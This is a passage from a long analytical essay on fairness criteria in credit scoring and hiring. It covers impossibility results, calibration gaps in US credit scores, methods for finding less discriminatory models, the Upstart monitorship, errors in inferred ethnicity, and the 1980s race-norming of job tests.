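Since a and v are the same for both groups, only the first term differs. It is 9 for group A and 4 for group B, so the error rate in group A has to be 2.25 times as high.

The lender can equalise this error rate only by giving up one of the other equalities. If it approves 19% of bad applicants in group A, as it does in group B, and keeps the repayment rate among approved borrowers at 95%, it can approve only 40% of good applicants in group A. If it keeps approving 90% of those good applicants, 97.7% of its borrowers in group A will repay, compared with 95% in group B.

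In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a result similar to Chouldechova's, but for risk scores rather than the decisions based on them. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who default have the same average score in every group, and people who repay also have the same average score in every group.

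Suppose a share m of a group defaults, and the average predicted risk is u for the people who default and w for those who repay. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction for the whole group must equal m:

m = m × u + (1 − m) × w

This can be rearranged as w ÷ (1 − u) = m ÷ (1 − m). The right side is 1/9 for group A, where 10% default, and 1/4 for group B, where 20% do, so u and w can't both be the same in the two groups. For example, if people who default have an average predicted risk of 28% in both groups, people who repay will average 8% in group A and 18% in group B. A lender that prices by risk will then charge B's borrowers who repay more than A's.

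All three conditions can be satisfied in two situations. The first is when the groups repay at the same rate, so m is the same for both and the equations are consistent. Equal rates make it possible to satisfy the conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a lender could then do so by giving every applicant the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing between them. The second is when the model predicts perfectly, assigning a risk of 100% to everyone who defaults and 0% to everyone who repays, so there are no errors to distribute between the groups.

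The proof applies to any method of scoring applicants, whether by loan officers or by software. Adding ethnicity to a lender's model doesn't remove the conflict between the criteria unless the model then predicts perfectly.

### How large the conflict is when repayment rates are close

If 89% of group B would repay instead of 80%, and the other figures stay the same, the lender will approve 38.3% of B's bad applicants and 42.6% of A's. A one-point difference in repayment rates thus produces a difference of more than four points in error rates. The effect is this large because few people default, so one percentage point gives group B a tenth more bad applicants than group A (110 compared with 100). If about half of each group defaulted, a one-point difference would change the ratio between the two error rates by only about 4%.

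Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the conflict is less serious in practice because few people insist on exact equality. They suggest that a gap between groups of 2%, 5% or even 10% in an error rate may be acceptable, depending on the use. If small gaps are allowed in every criterion at once, they found, the formula permits many combinations of error rates, even for groups with moderately different outcomes. In experiments on five real datasets, they also found models that met these relaxed criteria. Meeting them could be easier when the decision-maker had few loans or interviews to offer.

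Suppose repayment rates are 90% in group A and 80% in group B, and the lender still approves 90% of the applicants in each group who would repay. If 97% of approved borrowers in A repay and 94% in B, the lender has approved 25% of A's applicants who would not repay and 23% of B's. The groups then differ by at most three percentage points on any of these three measures: approval of those who would repay, approval of those who would not, and repayment among approved borrowers.

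Whether those gaps are small is debatable. Repayment rates of 97% and 94% mean default rates of 3% and 6%, so loans to group B default twice as often, and a lender that charged both groups the same interest would notice. The model would also have to be quite accurate, because a calibrated score that lets a lender approve 90% of good applicants and only 25% of bad ones must have an AUC of at least about 0.82. The model in the audit of the online platform had an AUC of 0.665.

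Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal repayment rates or the model's predictions are nearly perfect. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, who allow much larger gaps.

### Two opposite biases in American credit scores

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) shows both sides of the conflict in VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score. The score runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years. Its formula can't use race, income, address or age. The study linked credit records for more than 25 million Americans to census and tax data that include self-reported race.

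The researchers took the scores of people born between 1978 and 1985 as they stood in 2016 and checked who fell 90 days behind by 2020. These are the results for people with a score of 650, which is between the median scores for Black and white people:

| Group | Share who fell at least 90 days behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
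| Asian | 39% |

The score favours Black borrowers when judged by calibration. A lender that accepts everyone with a score of at least 650 takes a bigger risk on a Black applicant who only just qualifies than on a white one. The calibration error is largest for people in their early to mid-twenties, who have short credit histories, but it persists at all ages.

The reverse test groups people by whether they fell 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, then compares the scores they had beforehand. Among those who did not, Black people's initial scores averaged 75 points lower than white people's, and Hispanic people's averaged 36 points lower. Among those who did, the gaps were 39 points for Black people and 9 points for Hispanic people. By this test, the score puts both groups at a disadvantage.

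Horwich (2026), in the Minneapolis Fed article *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that even among 25-year-olds with no late payments before or after that age, Black consumers had average credit scores more than 30 points below those of white consumers. The gap shrinks by more than half by middle age.

Correcting one bias would make the other worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score included the predictive information in race, the gap between average Black and white scores would grow from 100 points to about 130. Among borrowers who go on to repay, Black borrowers' scores would then be even further below white borrowers' scores. An earlier version of the study, *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), concludes that removing both biases requires reducing the differences in late payment.

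### How ZIP codes hid the first bias

VantageScore's own 2022 analysis found no such problem with calibration. The company did not know individuals' race, so it used the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis, got the same result, and showed that the main reason for it was the use of ZIP-code data in place of individuals' race.

An area's make-up can hide a gap between Black and white people with the same score. Suppose two ZIP codes contain equal numbers of people with a score of 650. Those in the first are 60% Black and 40% white, and those in the second are 10% Black and 90% white. If 61% of the Black people and 47% of the white people fall behind in both places, the overall rates are 55.4% in the first ZIP code and 48.4% in the second.

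An analyst who knows only the area must count each resident of the first ZIP code as 60% Black and 40% white, including the white residents who are less likely to fall behind. This gives estimated rates of 54.4% for Black people and 50.6% for white people, a gap of 3.8 points when the real gap is 14. Lenders that check their models with ZIP codes could underestimate gaps in the same way. BISG, which adds surnames, should separate the groups better, but it has the same weakness wherever surnames say little about ethnicity.

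Earlier studies with individual data support the newer finding. The Federal Reserve's economists found that Black people in their 2003 sample fell behind on payments more often than white people with the same score. For mortgages, two studies that Bakker and colleagues cite found higher delinquency among Black borrowers with similar scores, but Blattner and Nelson found no such bias among applicants. One possible reason is that mortgage lenders check income and savings as well as the score.

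The 61% figure is the share of Black borrowers with this score who were seriously late on any account over four years, not the share who would default on a new loan. Young adults most often fall behind on phone, utility and similar bills, and someone who misses a phone bill might still make every car payment. Low scores may also cause some of the late payments they predict, if people with low scores have to borrow at higher rates. The study measures how well the score predicts what happened, and can't separate out that effect.

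### Why average default rates mislead

Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can suggest discrimination where there is none. The audit of the online platform largely avoided this problem by comparing returns. Comparing default rates can also hide discrimination, as the following applicants show.

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 200 |
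| 7% | 200 | 500 |
| 12% | 100 | 300 |

Suppose a prejudiced lender approves everyone in group A but refuses members of group B whose risk is 12%. Of its 1,000 borrowers in group A, 40 (4%) default, compared with 39 (5.6%) of its 700 borrowers in group B. The lender has refused 300 people in group B whose risk was no higher than that of some borrowers it accepted from group A, yet the average default rates make it look too generous to group B.

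The averages mislead because most borrowers are far from the cut-off. Group A has many very safe applicants, who lower its average risk however the lender treats the risky ones. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It is better to compare the people the lender only just approved. Here their risk is 12% in group A and 7% in group B, which reveals the prejudice. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) turns this comparison into a formal test, which requires people whose scores are exactly at the cut-off to have the same average outcome in every group.

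The test can be hard to apply because a lender may have few borrowers close to its cut-off, and an outsider may not know where the cut-off is.

Error rates have the same weakness. If a fair lender applies a 10% cut-off to everyone in the table, it refuses 100 people in group A, of whom 88 would have repaid, and 300 in group B, of whom 264 would have. It therefore turns away 9% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid and 29% of those in group B, even though it applies the same standard to both groups.

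A group's error rate can improve because the predictions got worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with the Broward County data, using their own risk score and assuming that judges would detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. They blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together, which moved most of them below the cut-off, including many of the riskiest. The share of harmless Black defendants above the cut-off fell to the white level only when the scores were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57.

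Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the impossibility proofs mostly show that flawed criteria conflict with each other, and that the lack of a model satisfying all of them is no great loss. They are right that unequal error rates don't prove unequal standards. But the error rate matters to a borrower who would have repaid, because it measures her chance of being wrongly refused. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about people who receive higher risk scores although they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

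Error rates are also still worth measuring because a large gap between groups can be a sign that the lender lacks information about one of them. The "true risk" in the fifth criterion is only the risk given what the lender knows, and thin credit files can prevent the lender from recognizing many of a group's safe applicants. The gap may have another cause, so the lender would need to check.

### What an aware model can satisfy

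A model that uses ethnicity can satisfy two of the five criteria, calibration within groups and a single cut-off on risk, in cases where a blind model can't.

| Criterion | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Always | Only if ethnicity never changes a decision |
| Calibration within groups | Only if ethnicity predicts nothing beyond the score | Yes, with enough data on each group |
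| Single cut-off on the best estimate of risk | Only if adding ethnicity would move nobody across the cut-off | Yes |
| Demographic parity | By chance, or if the lender builds the model to achieve it | The same, or with separate cut-offs |
| Equal error rates | By chance, or if the lender builds the model to achieve them | The same, or with separate cut-offs and some random decisions |

COMPAS illustrates the first two advantages, although the attribute is sex. Women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same score, and a woman with a score of seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. A judge who applied one cut-off to these scores would in effect hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), its Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in a sentencing tool because it improved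 accuracy. Regulation B bars American lenders from using such attributes in this way, even to correct an error in a group's scores.

A version of COMPAS that used sex as a feature would help women, but a credit score that used race would lower Black borrowers' scores and so tend to move approval rates further from demographic parity.

Neither calibration nor a single cut-off can correct label bias, such as when supervisors rate one group more harshly. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this limits the criterion they prefer. Their example is drug arrests, which overstate Black people's offending where police arrest them more often for the same conduct. They say there is no easy solution when arrests are the only data available.

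## Using ethnicity only to build and test a model

A lender can use the recorded or estimated ethnicity of past borrowers to choose its model's features, set its weights or choose between whole models, without using ethnicity in any individual decision. The legal risk and the amount by which this narrows the gap between groups both depend on the method.

### Searching among near-equal models

Lenders can usually build many models that predict default about equally well, because the features they choose from carry overlapping information. One model might rely on the age of an applicant's accounts and another on how much of her credit limit she uses. The two models could have almost the same AUC but refuse different people, as happened with the European car loans that Andreeva and Matuszyk studied.

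To search for a less discriminatory alternative, a lender first trains the most accurate model it can without using ethnicity. It then trains hundreds or thousands of variants with different features or software settings, and measures each variant's AUC and its approval rate for each ethnic group. It needs ethnic data only for this last step. Suppose the original model has an AUC of 0.700 and approves Black applicants at 0.75 times the white rate. One variant has an AUC of 0.698 and a ratio of 0.83, and another has an AUC of 0.685 and a ratio of 0.90. The lender would adopt the first variant if it accepts a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC, and keep the original if it accepts none.

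Most lenders search less thoroughly than this, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US lending. Lenders usually used "drop-one" analysis, removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. This does little in a model with thousands of features, because the remaining features contain much of the same information as the one removed. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1–2% loss of performance.

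Others accepted no loss of accuracy. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on their measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. The interviewee pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decay by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a smaller loss should be unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce a racial gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders are less strict and accept an alternative if its performance is within the original's margin of error, or if it still beats an earlier version of their own model.

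*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. That is plausible for the past loans a lender uses in its search. The alternative is less certain to do as well with future applicants, because the best of 1,000 models on one set of data probably performed well partly by chance.

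Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced trial and error with an exact search for the linear model (a formula that adds up weighted features) with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good applicants it refuses. By default, the alternative may not refuse more good applicants or approve more bad ones than the original model. If no linear model qualifies, the program can prove it, although a more flexible model might still qualify.

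One of their datasets had 10,459 credit records but no data on ethnicity, so they divided applicants by whether they had a thin credit file. The original model's refusal rates for good applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points between the two groups, and the alternative model cut this gap to 3.3 points. On records held back for testing, the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3, but the alternative refused 52.1% of good applicants instead of 51.2% and approved 12.6% of bad ones instead of 11.6%.

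Gillis and her co-authors ran 18 such searches on three datasets, with sex as the protected attribute in the other two. The gap narrowed on the held-back data in 15 searches, but in only two were both error rates as low as the original model's. In 13, the alternative refused fewer good applicants but approved more bad ones, which may or may not be profitable for a lender. A lender should therefore test any alternative on loans not used in the search before claiming that it narrows the gap without raising either error rate.

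### Training with a penalty for unequal results

Instead of choosing among finished models, a lender can make the training software aim for a smaller gap. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest prediction error. The lender can add a penalty, so that the software minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap in approval rates)²

The lender chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty for a gap. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.0900 and a gap of 15 percentage points, and another has an error of 0.0915 and a gap of five points. With λ at zero, the software selects the first. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.0900 + 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.09225 and 0.0915 + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.09175, so it selects the second, which has the lower total. The software needs the ethnicity of every past borrower to calculate the gap, but the finished formula does not include ethnicity.

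In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each borrower's group from what the first has learned, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions are accurate. Upstart, an online lending company, describes this as its own approach in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*.

Reweighing has a similar effect without a penalty. The lender gives each past loan a weight before training, so that both groups appear to have defaulted at the same rate. If group B received 20% of all loans, and both groups defaulted at the overall rate of 10%, B's defaults would make up 2% of all loans. If they actually make up 4%, the lender counts each one as half a loan. The lender weights the other loans by the same method. This removes a real difference in default rates from the training data, so the model will tend to underestimate group B's risk.

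*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tested these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study assigned people to a disadvantaged group by surname and postcode area. An ordinary regression approved that group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Reweighing raised this ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. A neural network had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a ratio of only 0.58. A third model, trained with an adversary, had an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84.

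These results suggest that a lender can close much of the gap by giving up about one point of AUC, but the study's figures are inconsistent. A ratio of 0.67 and the reported gap of 5.7 percentage points imply that the regression approved about 12% of one group and 17% of the other. Only 15.2% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that refused so many people could not have reached the 78.5% accuracy that the study reports. Its average squared error of 0.162 is also worse than the 0.129 that the lender would get by assigning everyone the average risk. It is still believable that a lender can narrow the gap by giving up some accuracy, but the study's figures are not a reliable guide to how much.

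### Estimating with ethnicity, then averaging it out

In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a method for removing proxy effects without trying to equalise results. The lender first trains a model that includes ethnicity, so that the other features don't act as proxies for it. The lender then scores every applicant using the average value of the ethnicity variable across all borrowers instead of the applicant's own.

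In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, where some borrowers had recently moved house, a regression that includes ethnicity finds

risk = 5% + 2 points if moved + 4 points if in group B

Since 20% of borrowers belong to group B, the lender replaces the last term with 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points for everyone. Applicants who stayed get 5.8%, and applicants who moved get 7.8%.

| Borrowers | Share who defaulted | Blind model | Ethnicity averaged out |
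|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, stayed | 5% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Group A, moved | 7% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Group B, stayed | 9% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Group B, moved | 11% | 9.4% | 7.8% |

Moving now counts for two points, its true effect, instead of four. This can change who gets a loan. Suppose a missed payment adds three points and is equally common in both groups, whether or not people have moved. The blind model ranks someone who moved as riskier than someone who missed a payment, although the opposite is true within each group. The model that averages out ethnicity ranks them correctly.

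The drawback is worse calibration. The new model predicts an average risk of 7.0% for group B, but 10.2% of the group default. The blind model's prediction of 7.8% is closer because its exaggerated weight on moving captures part of the group's extra risk.

With a more complicated model, the lender can score each applicant twice, once as a member of each group, and take a weighted average. For someone who moved, the average is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 11%, or 7.8% again.

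Pope and Sydnor's method helps only if the model contains proxies for ethnicity. When the Federal Reserve economists applied nearly the same method to their credit score, Black borrowers' scores hardly changed.

### Finding the features behind a gap

A lender may prefer to repair a model it already uses. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, begin with a statistical test of whether the gap between groups could be due to chance. Suppose a model approves 420 of 600 applicants in group A (70%) and 248 of 400 in group B (62%). A chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if approval rates were equal, and here it gives 6.9. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the model fails the test.

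The lender then gives every applicant the same value for one feature, such as 24 months in the current job, and reruns the unchanged model and the test. If the model now approves 69% of group A and 66% of group B, the statistic falls to 1.0 and the model passes. Time in the job is then a "candidate variable", which the lender can neutralise by keeping it at 24 months for everyone. The lender repeats this for other features and values, and picks the combination of fairness and accuracy it prefers.

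Hurlin and colleagues tested for differences between men and women. When they left sex out, most of their models passed, but some highly flexible ones still failed. The settings that control how a model learns also strongly affected the results. Neutralising a single feature was sometimes enough to make a model pass with little loss of accuracy.

A model can pass the test while a gap remains. In the example the gap is three percentage points, which would easily fail the test with 100,000 applicants instead of 1,000. Hurlin and his co-authors used a public set of 1,000 German applicants, according to Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024) in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, so only large gaps would have been significant. The 2024 study compared fairness methods on that set and four other public ones, and it lists sex, age and marital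 status among the protected attributes but not ethnicity. Much of the evidence on these methods therefore concerns attributes other than ethnicity.

### The objection that this is indirect favouritism

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) that a model trained to equalise results without using the protected attribute often treats groups differently anyway, through other features. In their example, an employer hires by years of experience, and women have fewer years on average. A model that must select more women without data on applicants' sex learns to favour long hair. This benefits long-haired men, while short-haired women lose jobs they would otherwise have got.

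They also prove that separate cut-offs for each group are the most accurate way to reach a given level of equality. The 10,000 borrowers illustrate both points. Suppose they are now applicants with the same risks as before, and the lender can fund only 5,000 of them. The lender knows only whether each applicant moved and, in the last case, the applicant's ethnicity.

| How the lender chooses | Group A approved | Group B approved | Defaults |
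|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, safest applicants first | 56% | 25% | 270 |
| Equal approval rates, without seeing ethnicity | 50% | 50% | 310 |
| Equal approval rates, with separate cut-offs | 50% | 50% | 294 |

If the lender cannot see ethnicity, it can equalise the approval rates only by ignoring whether people moved and choosing at random. It then approves 400 of the 800 members of group B who stayed and 600 of the 1,200 who moved. With separate cut-offs, it approves all 800 who stayed and 200 who moved. The indirect method causes 16 more defaults and gives 400 loans to riskier members of group B instead of safer ones.

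This is a strong argument against heavy penalties, but a lender can't act on its conclusion, because openly using a different cut-off for each ethnic group is disparate treatment. The objection is also weaker against the other methods. Choosing among near-equal models limits how much accuracy the lender can lose. Pope and Sydnor's method stops features from standing in for ethnicity, which is the opposite of what Lipton and his co-authors criticise.

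### Whether it is disparate treatment

A lender can argue that none of these methods treats anyone differently because of ethnicity. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would not change her score, so she can't use the argument that defeated the employer in *Manhart*.

The opposing argument is that race can be the reason for choosing the model. Suppose a lender replaces its original model because that model approved too few Black applicants. A white applicant who would have got a loan under the original model could argue that he lost the loan because of race. The New Haven firefighters made a similar argument in *Ricci* after the city threw out their exam results.

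But *Ricci* also helps the lender. New Haven acted after the firefighters had studied for the exam and passed it, but the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A lender that chooses a model before anyone applies is in a similar position. Still, *Ricci* interpreted Title VII, whereas under Regulation B a creditor may not "consider" race in any aspect of a credit transaction. It is unsettled whether that rule covers building a model before anyone has applied.

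One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lending industry does not think it can use demographic data directly to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Many lenders keep ethnic data from the people who build their models and give it to a separate compliance team. Some modellers don't see the test results either, so when the compliance team tells them to change the model, they have to guess how.

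One lender gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's ethnicity. The lender limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. Several interviewees were comfortable using ethnic data to compare models after training, and one had used adversarial debiasing and found it much more effective than drop-one analysis. Black and her co-authors reject the view that such methods are disparate treatment.

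The penalty method is riskier under the CFPB's 2026 commentary, which still forbids proxies designed to help or harm a group. If training rewards the use of features common among Black applicants, those features could count as such proxies. Pope and Sydnor's method should be easier to defend based on its effect, but the lender would have to explain to a regulator why its first regression included race.

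### The Upstart monitorship

The most public search for alternatives began with a dispute over Upstart, whose model used information about applicants' education. The CFPB had given the company a no-action letter in 2017, a statement that it did not plan to take enforcement action. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) report in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that several Democratic senators objected that using educational data could lead to discrimination against minorities.

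In December 2020, Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its lending. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm would serve as a neutral and independent monitor and choose how to test whether the model complied with fair-lending law.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the monitor, Relman Colfax, treated a gap in approval rates as a reason to look for alternatives, not as proof of a violation. In September 2022 it reported finding a less discriminatory model that would probably have been viable. Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor did not recommend adopting the alternative, according to Relman Colfax's summary of the case. It recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current model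 and to future updates.

The monitorship ended on 27 March 2024 without agreement on that search. According to Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the monitor had found lower approval rates for Black applicants, but no gaps in pricing and no evidence that any feature was a close proxy for a protected group. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The exception was a change that the monitor thought would let Upstart approve more disadvantaged applicants. Upstart said the change would make the model less accurate, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*.

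In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor called this issue critical and criticised the assumption that an alternative must perform exactly as well as the original, regardless of uncertainty in the measurement. In Coots and colleagues' audit of the online lending platform, the blind model's AUC had a margin of error of about ±0.003, so a lender that rejected an alternative for scoring 0.001 lower might be reacting to noise. Upstart could reply that comparing two models on the same loans is more precise than this margin suggests, and that a small loss of accuracy can be real and cost money. The monitor's argument is stronger when the difference is too small to detect even in such a comparison. For larger differences, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups, and neither the statute nor the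 regulators had set a number.

### What the 2026 federal change does to the incentive

Lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than avoiding a lawsuit. CFPB examiners could inspect a lender routinely, without suspecting wrongdoing, but a rejected borrower who sues has no such access.

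The CFPB had already said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence, and since July 2026 its regulation has not covered disparate impact. That removes the federal reason to search for fairer models in most consumer lending, and may give lenders a reason not to search. A lender that finds a fairer model and rejects it creates evidence for plaintiffs in states that still recognise disparate impact. If it adopts the model, it risks a complaint that it acted because of race.

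Some lenders will continue because of state law, mortgage law or the possibility that federal policy will change again. The interviews can't show how many will continue, because they took place before the rule was final and did not include smaller lenders or state regulators. They suggest that many teams will struggle to justify their budgets, since executives could overrule these teams even when the law was stricter.

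### How errors in inferred ethnicity distort an audit

All of these methods require the ethnicity of past borrowers, which most American lenders outside the mortgage market estimate with BISG. Lenders are allowed to ask applicants directly for a self-test, but Kumar and colleagues say this is very uncommon, perhaps because lenders fear the answers would help someone sue them. Black and colleagues add that regulators' acceptance of BISG has given lenders another reason not to ask.

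Suppose Black borrowers pay 12% interest on average and white borrowers 10%. BISG labels 1,000 borrowers as Black, of whom 750 really are, and 9,000 as white, of whom 450 are actually Black. If the errors are random, the first group pays an average of 11.5% and the second 10.1%. The auditor measures a gap of 1.4 points when the real one is two:

measured gap = real gap × (75% − 5%)

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) generalises this result to several groups. Each estimated effect is a mixture of the true effects for all the groups, usually pulled towards the majority's. Even labels that are accurate overall can produce a misleading gap, because a small share of a large group, if mislabelled, can make up a large share of the people labelled as members of a small group.

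The errors are often not random, and in that case they can exaggerate a gap. Suppose interest rates depend partly on the neighbourhood. Everyone labelled white pays 10%, while those labelled Black pay 13% if they are Black and 12% if they are white. The measured gap is about 2.8 points but the real gap is only 1.8, because the audit counts better-off Black borrowers as white and poorer white borrowers as Black.

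Both kinds of error occur in practice. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes and found that estimated race made some gaps look smaller and others larger. They also cite two mortgage studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps. Chalavadi and colleagues cite research in which BISG understated approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. In their own test on voters in three southern states, BISG classified 28.0% of non-white people as white.

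Searching for alternative models can make the problem worse, because the lender is looking for the one with the smallest measured gap. If BISG identifies Black borrowers mainly in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the search will favour models that help people there, including white residents, and may do nothing for Black applicants elsewhere. Errors also weaken Pope and Sydnor's method. When the recorded ethnicity is often wrong, the regression underestimates its effect, and the other features still partly act as proxies for ethnicity. A lender can reduce these risks by checking its results on a smaller sample of people who have reported their own ethnicity.

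### Testing for bias under the EU's AI Act

European lenders and employers first need permission to hold data on ethnic origin, since the GDPR bans most uses of it. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created an exception for providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness and for selecting job applicants.

The exception let providers process ethnic data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the ethnic data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they had corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

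The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It can now also cover systems outside the high-risk category and companies that use an AI system they did not develop, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. Parliament and the member states kept the "strictly necessary" test, rejecting the European Commission's proposal to relax it to "necessary". The amendments also postponed the main obligations for high-risk credit and hiring systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

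The exception allows lenders to use ethnic data to correct bias, but they must still obtain the data, and European lenders have no equivalent of the US census tables on surnames. The Southern European study had to use software that infers the origin of surnames, which is likely to cause the same kinds of error as BISG. The exception also does not specify which corrections are lawful. A lender that retrains its model to approve more members of one group must still comply with the Race Equality Directive.

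## Score adjustments and loan programmes that favour disadvantaged groups

Lenders and employers can also openly favour a disadvantaged ethnic group by converting scores into rankings within each ethnic group, setting a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, or reserving a programme for its members.

Converted scores and separate cut-offs can lead to the same decisions, but an employer that sees only converted scores may not realise that two applicants with the same score did very differently on the test. A reserved programme leaves the ordinary assessment unchanged and offers a benefit that other applicants can't get, such as a lower interest rate.

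### Percentiles within each ethnic group

In the 1980s, US public employment offices converted scores on a large scale. They referred job seekers to employers in order of their results on the General Aptitude Test Battery. The Labor Department believed wider use of the test would make the workforce more productive. But Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below, according to psychologist Linda Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994). The department feared that employers would avoid a test that exposed them to disparate-impact claims.

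From 1981, the offices therefore reported how each applicant ranked among people of the same group. They used three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* shows the percentiles that applicants with a raw score of 300 would get:

| Type of job | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, cabinetmakers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 39 |
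| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |
| Helpers in agriculture and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

The score conversion ranked a Black applicant for a machinist's job 40 points above a white applicant with the same raw score. It did not always help minorities, though. For helpers' jobs, it ranked a Hispanic applicant one point below a white applicant with the same raw score.

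By 1991, agencies in more than 30 states were converting job applicants' test scores into percentiles that depended on their ethnicity. About 600,000 applicants took the test each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. Employers received the percentiles without the applicants' ethnicity, and applicants did not know that ethnicity affected their ranking. In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the practice discriminated against white applicants. The Labor Department agreed not to expand it until a committee of the National Research Council had studied the test.

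### The committee's argument for adjusting scores

*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, puts the average correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.30 after statistical corrections. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90% of the jobs studied. At 0.30, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance.

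A test this weak rejects many people who would do the job well, and more of them come from groups with lower average scores. The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who were already employed. It divided their test scores and their supervisors' ratings into high and low:

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
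| Poor at the job | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among good carpenters, 85% of those who were white passed the test, but only half of those who were Black did. Among carpenters who passed, 87% of those who were white were good at the job, compared with 62% of those who were Black. The test therefore over-predicted Black carpenters' performance while screening out a larger share of the good ones, which illustrates how fairness criteria can conflict.

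The committee decided that equally good workers should have about the same chance of a referral. The necessary adjustment follows from the correlation. Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by m standard deviations, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If the correlation between scores and performance is r, the groups' average performance differs by r × m. Among workers who perform equally well, average scores still differ by

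m − r × (r × m) = (1 − r²) × m

With r at 0.30, an employment office would have to add 91% of the gap to each minority applicant's score. This is almost the same as ranking applicants within their own groups, which removes the whole gap. A perfect test would have an r of 1 and need no adjustment.

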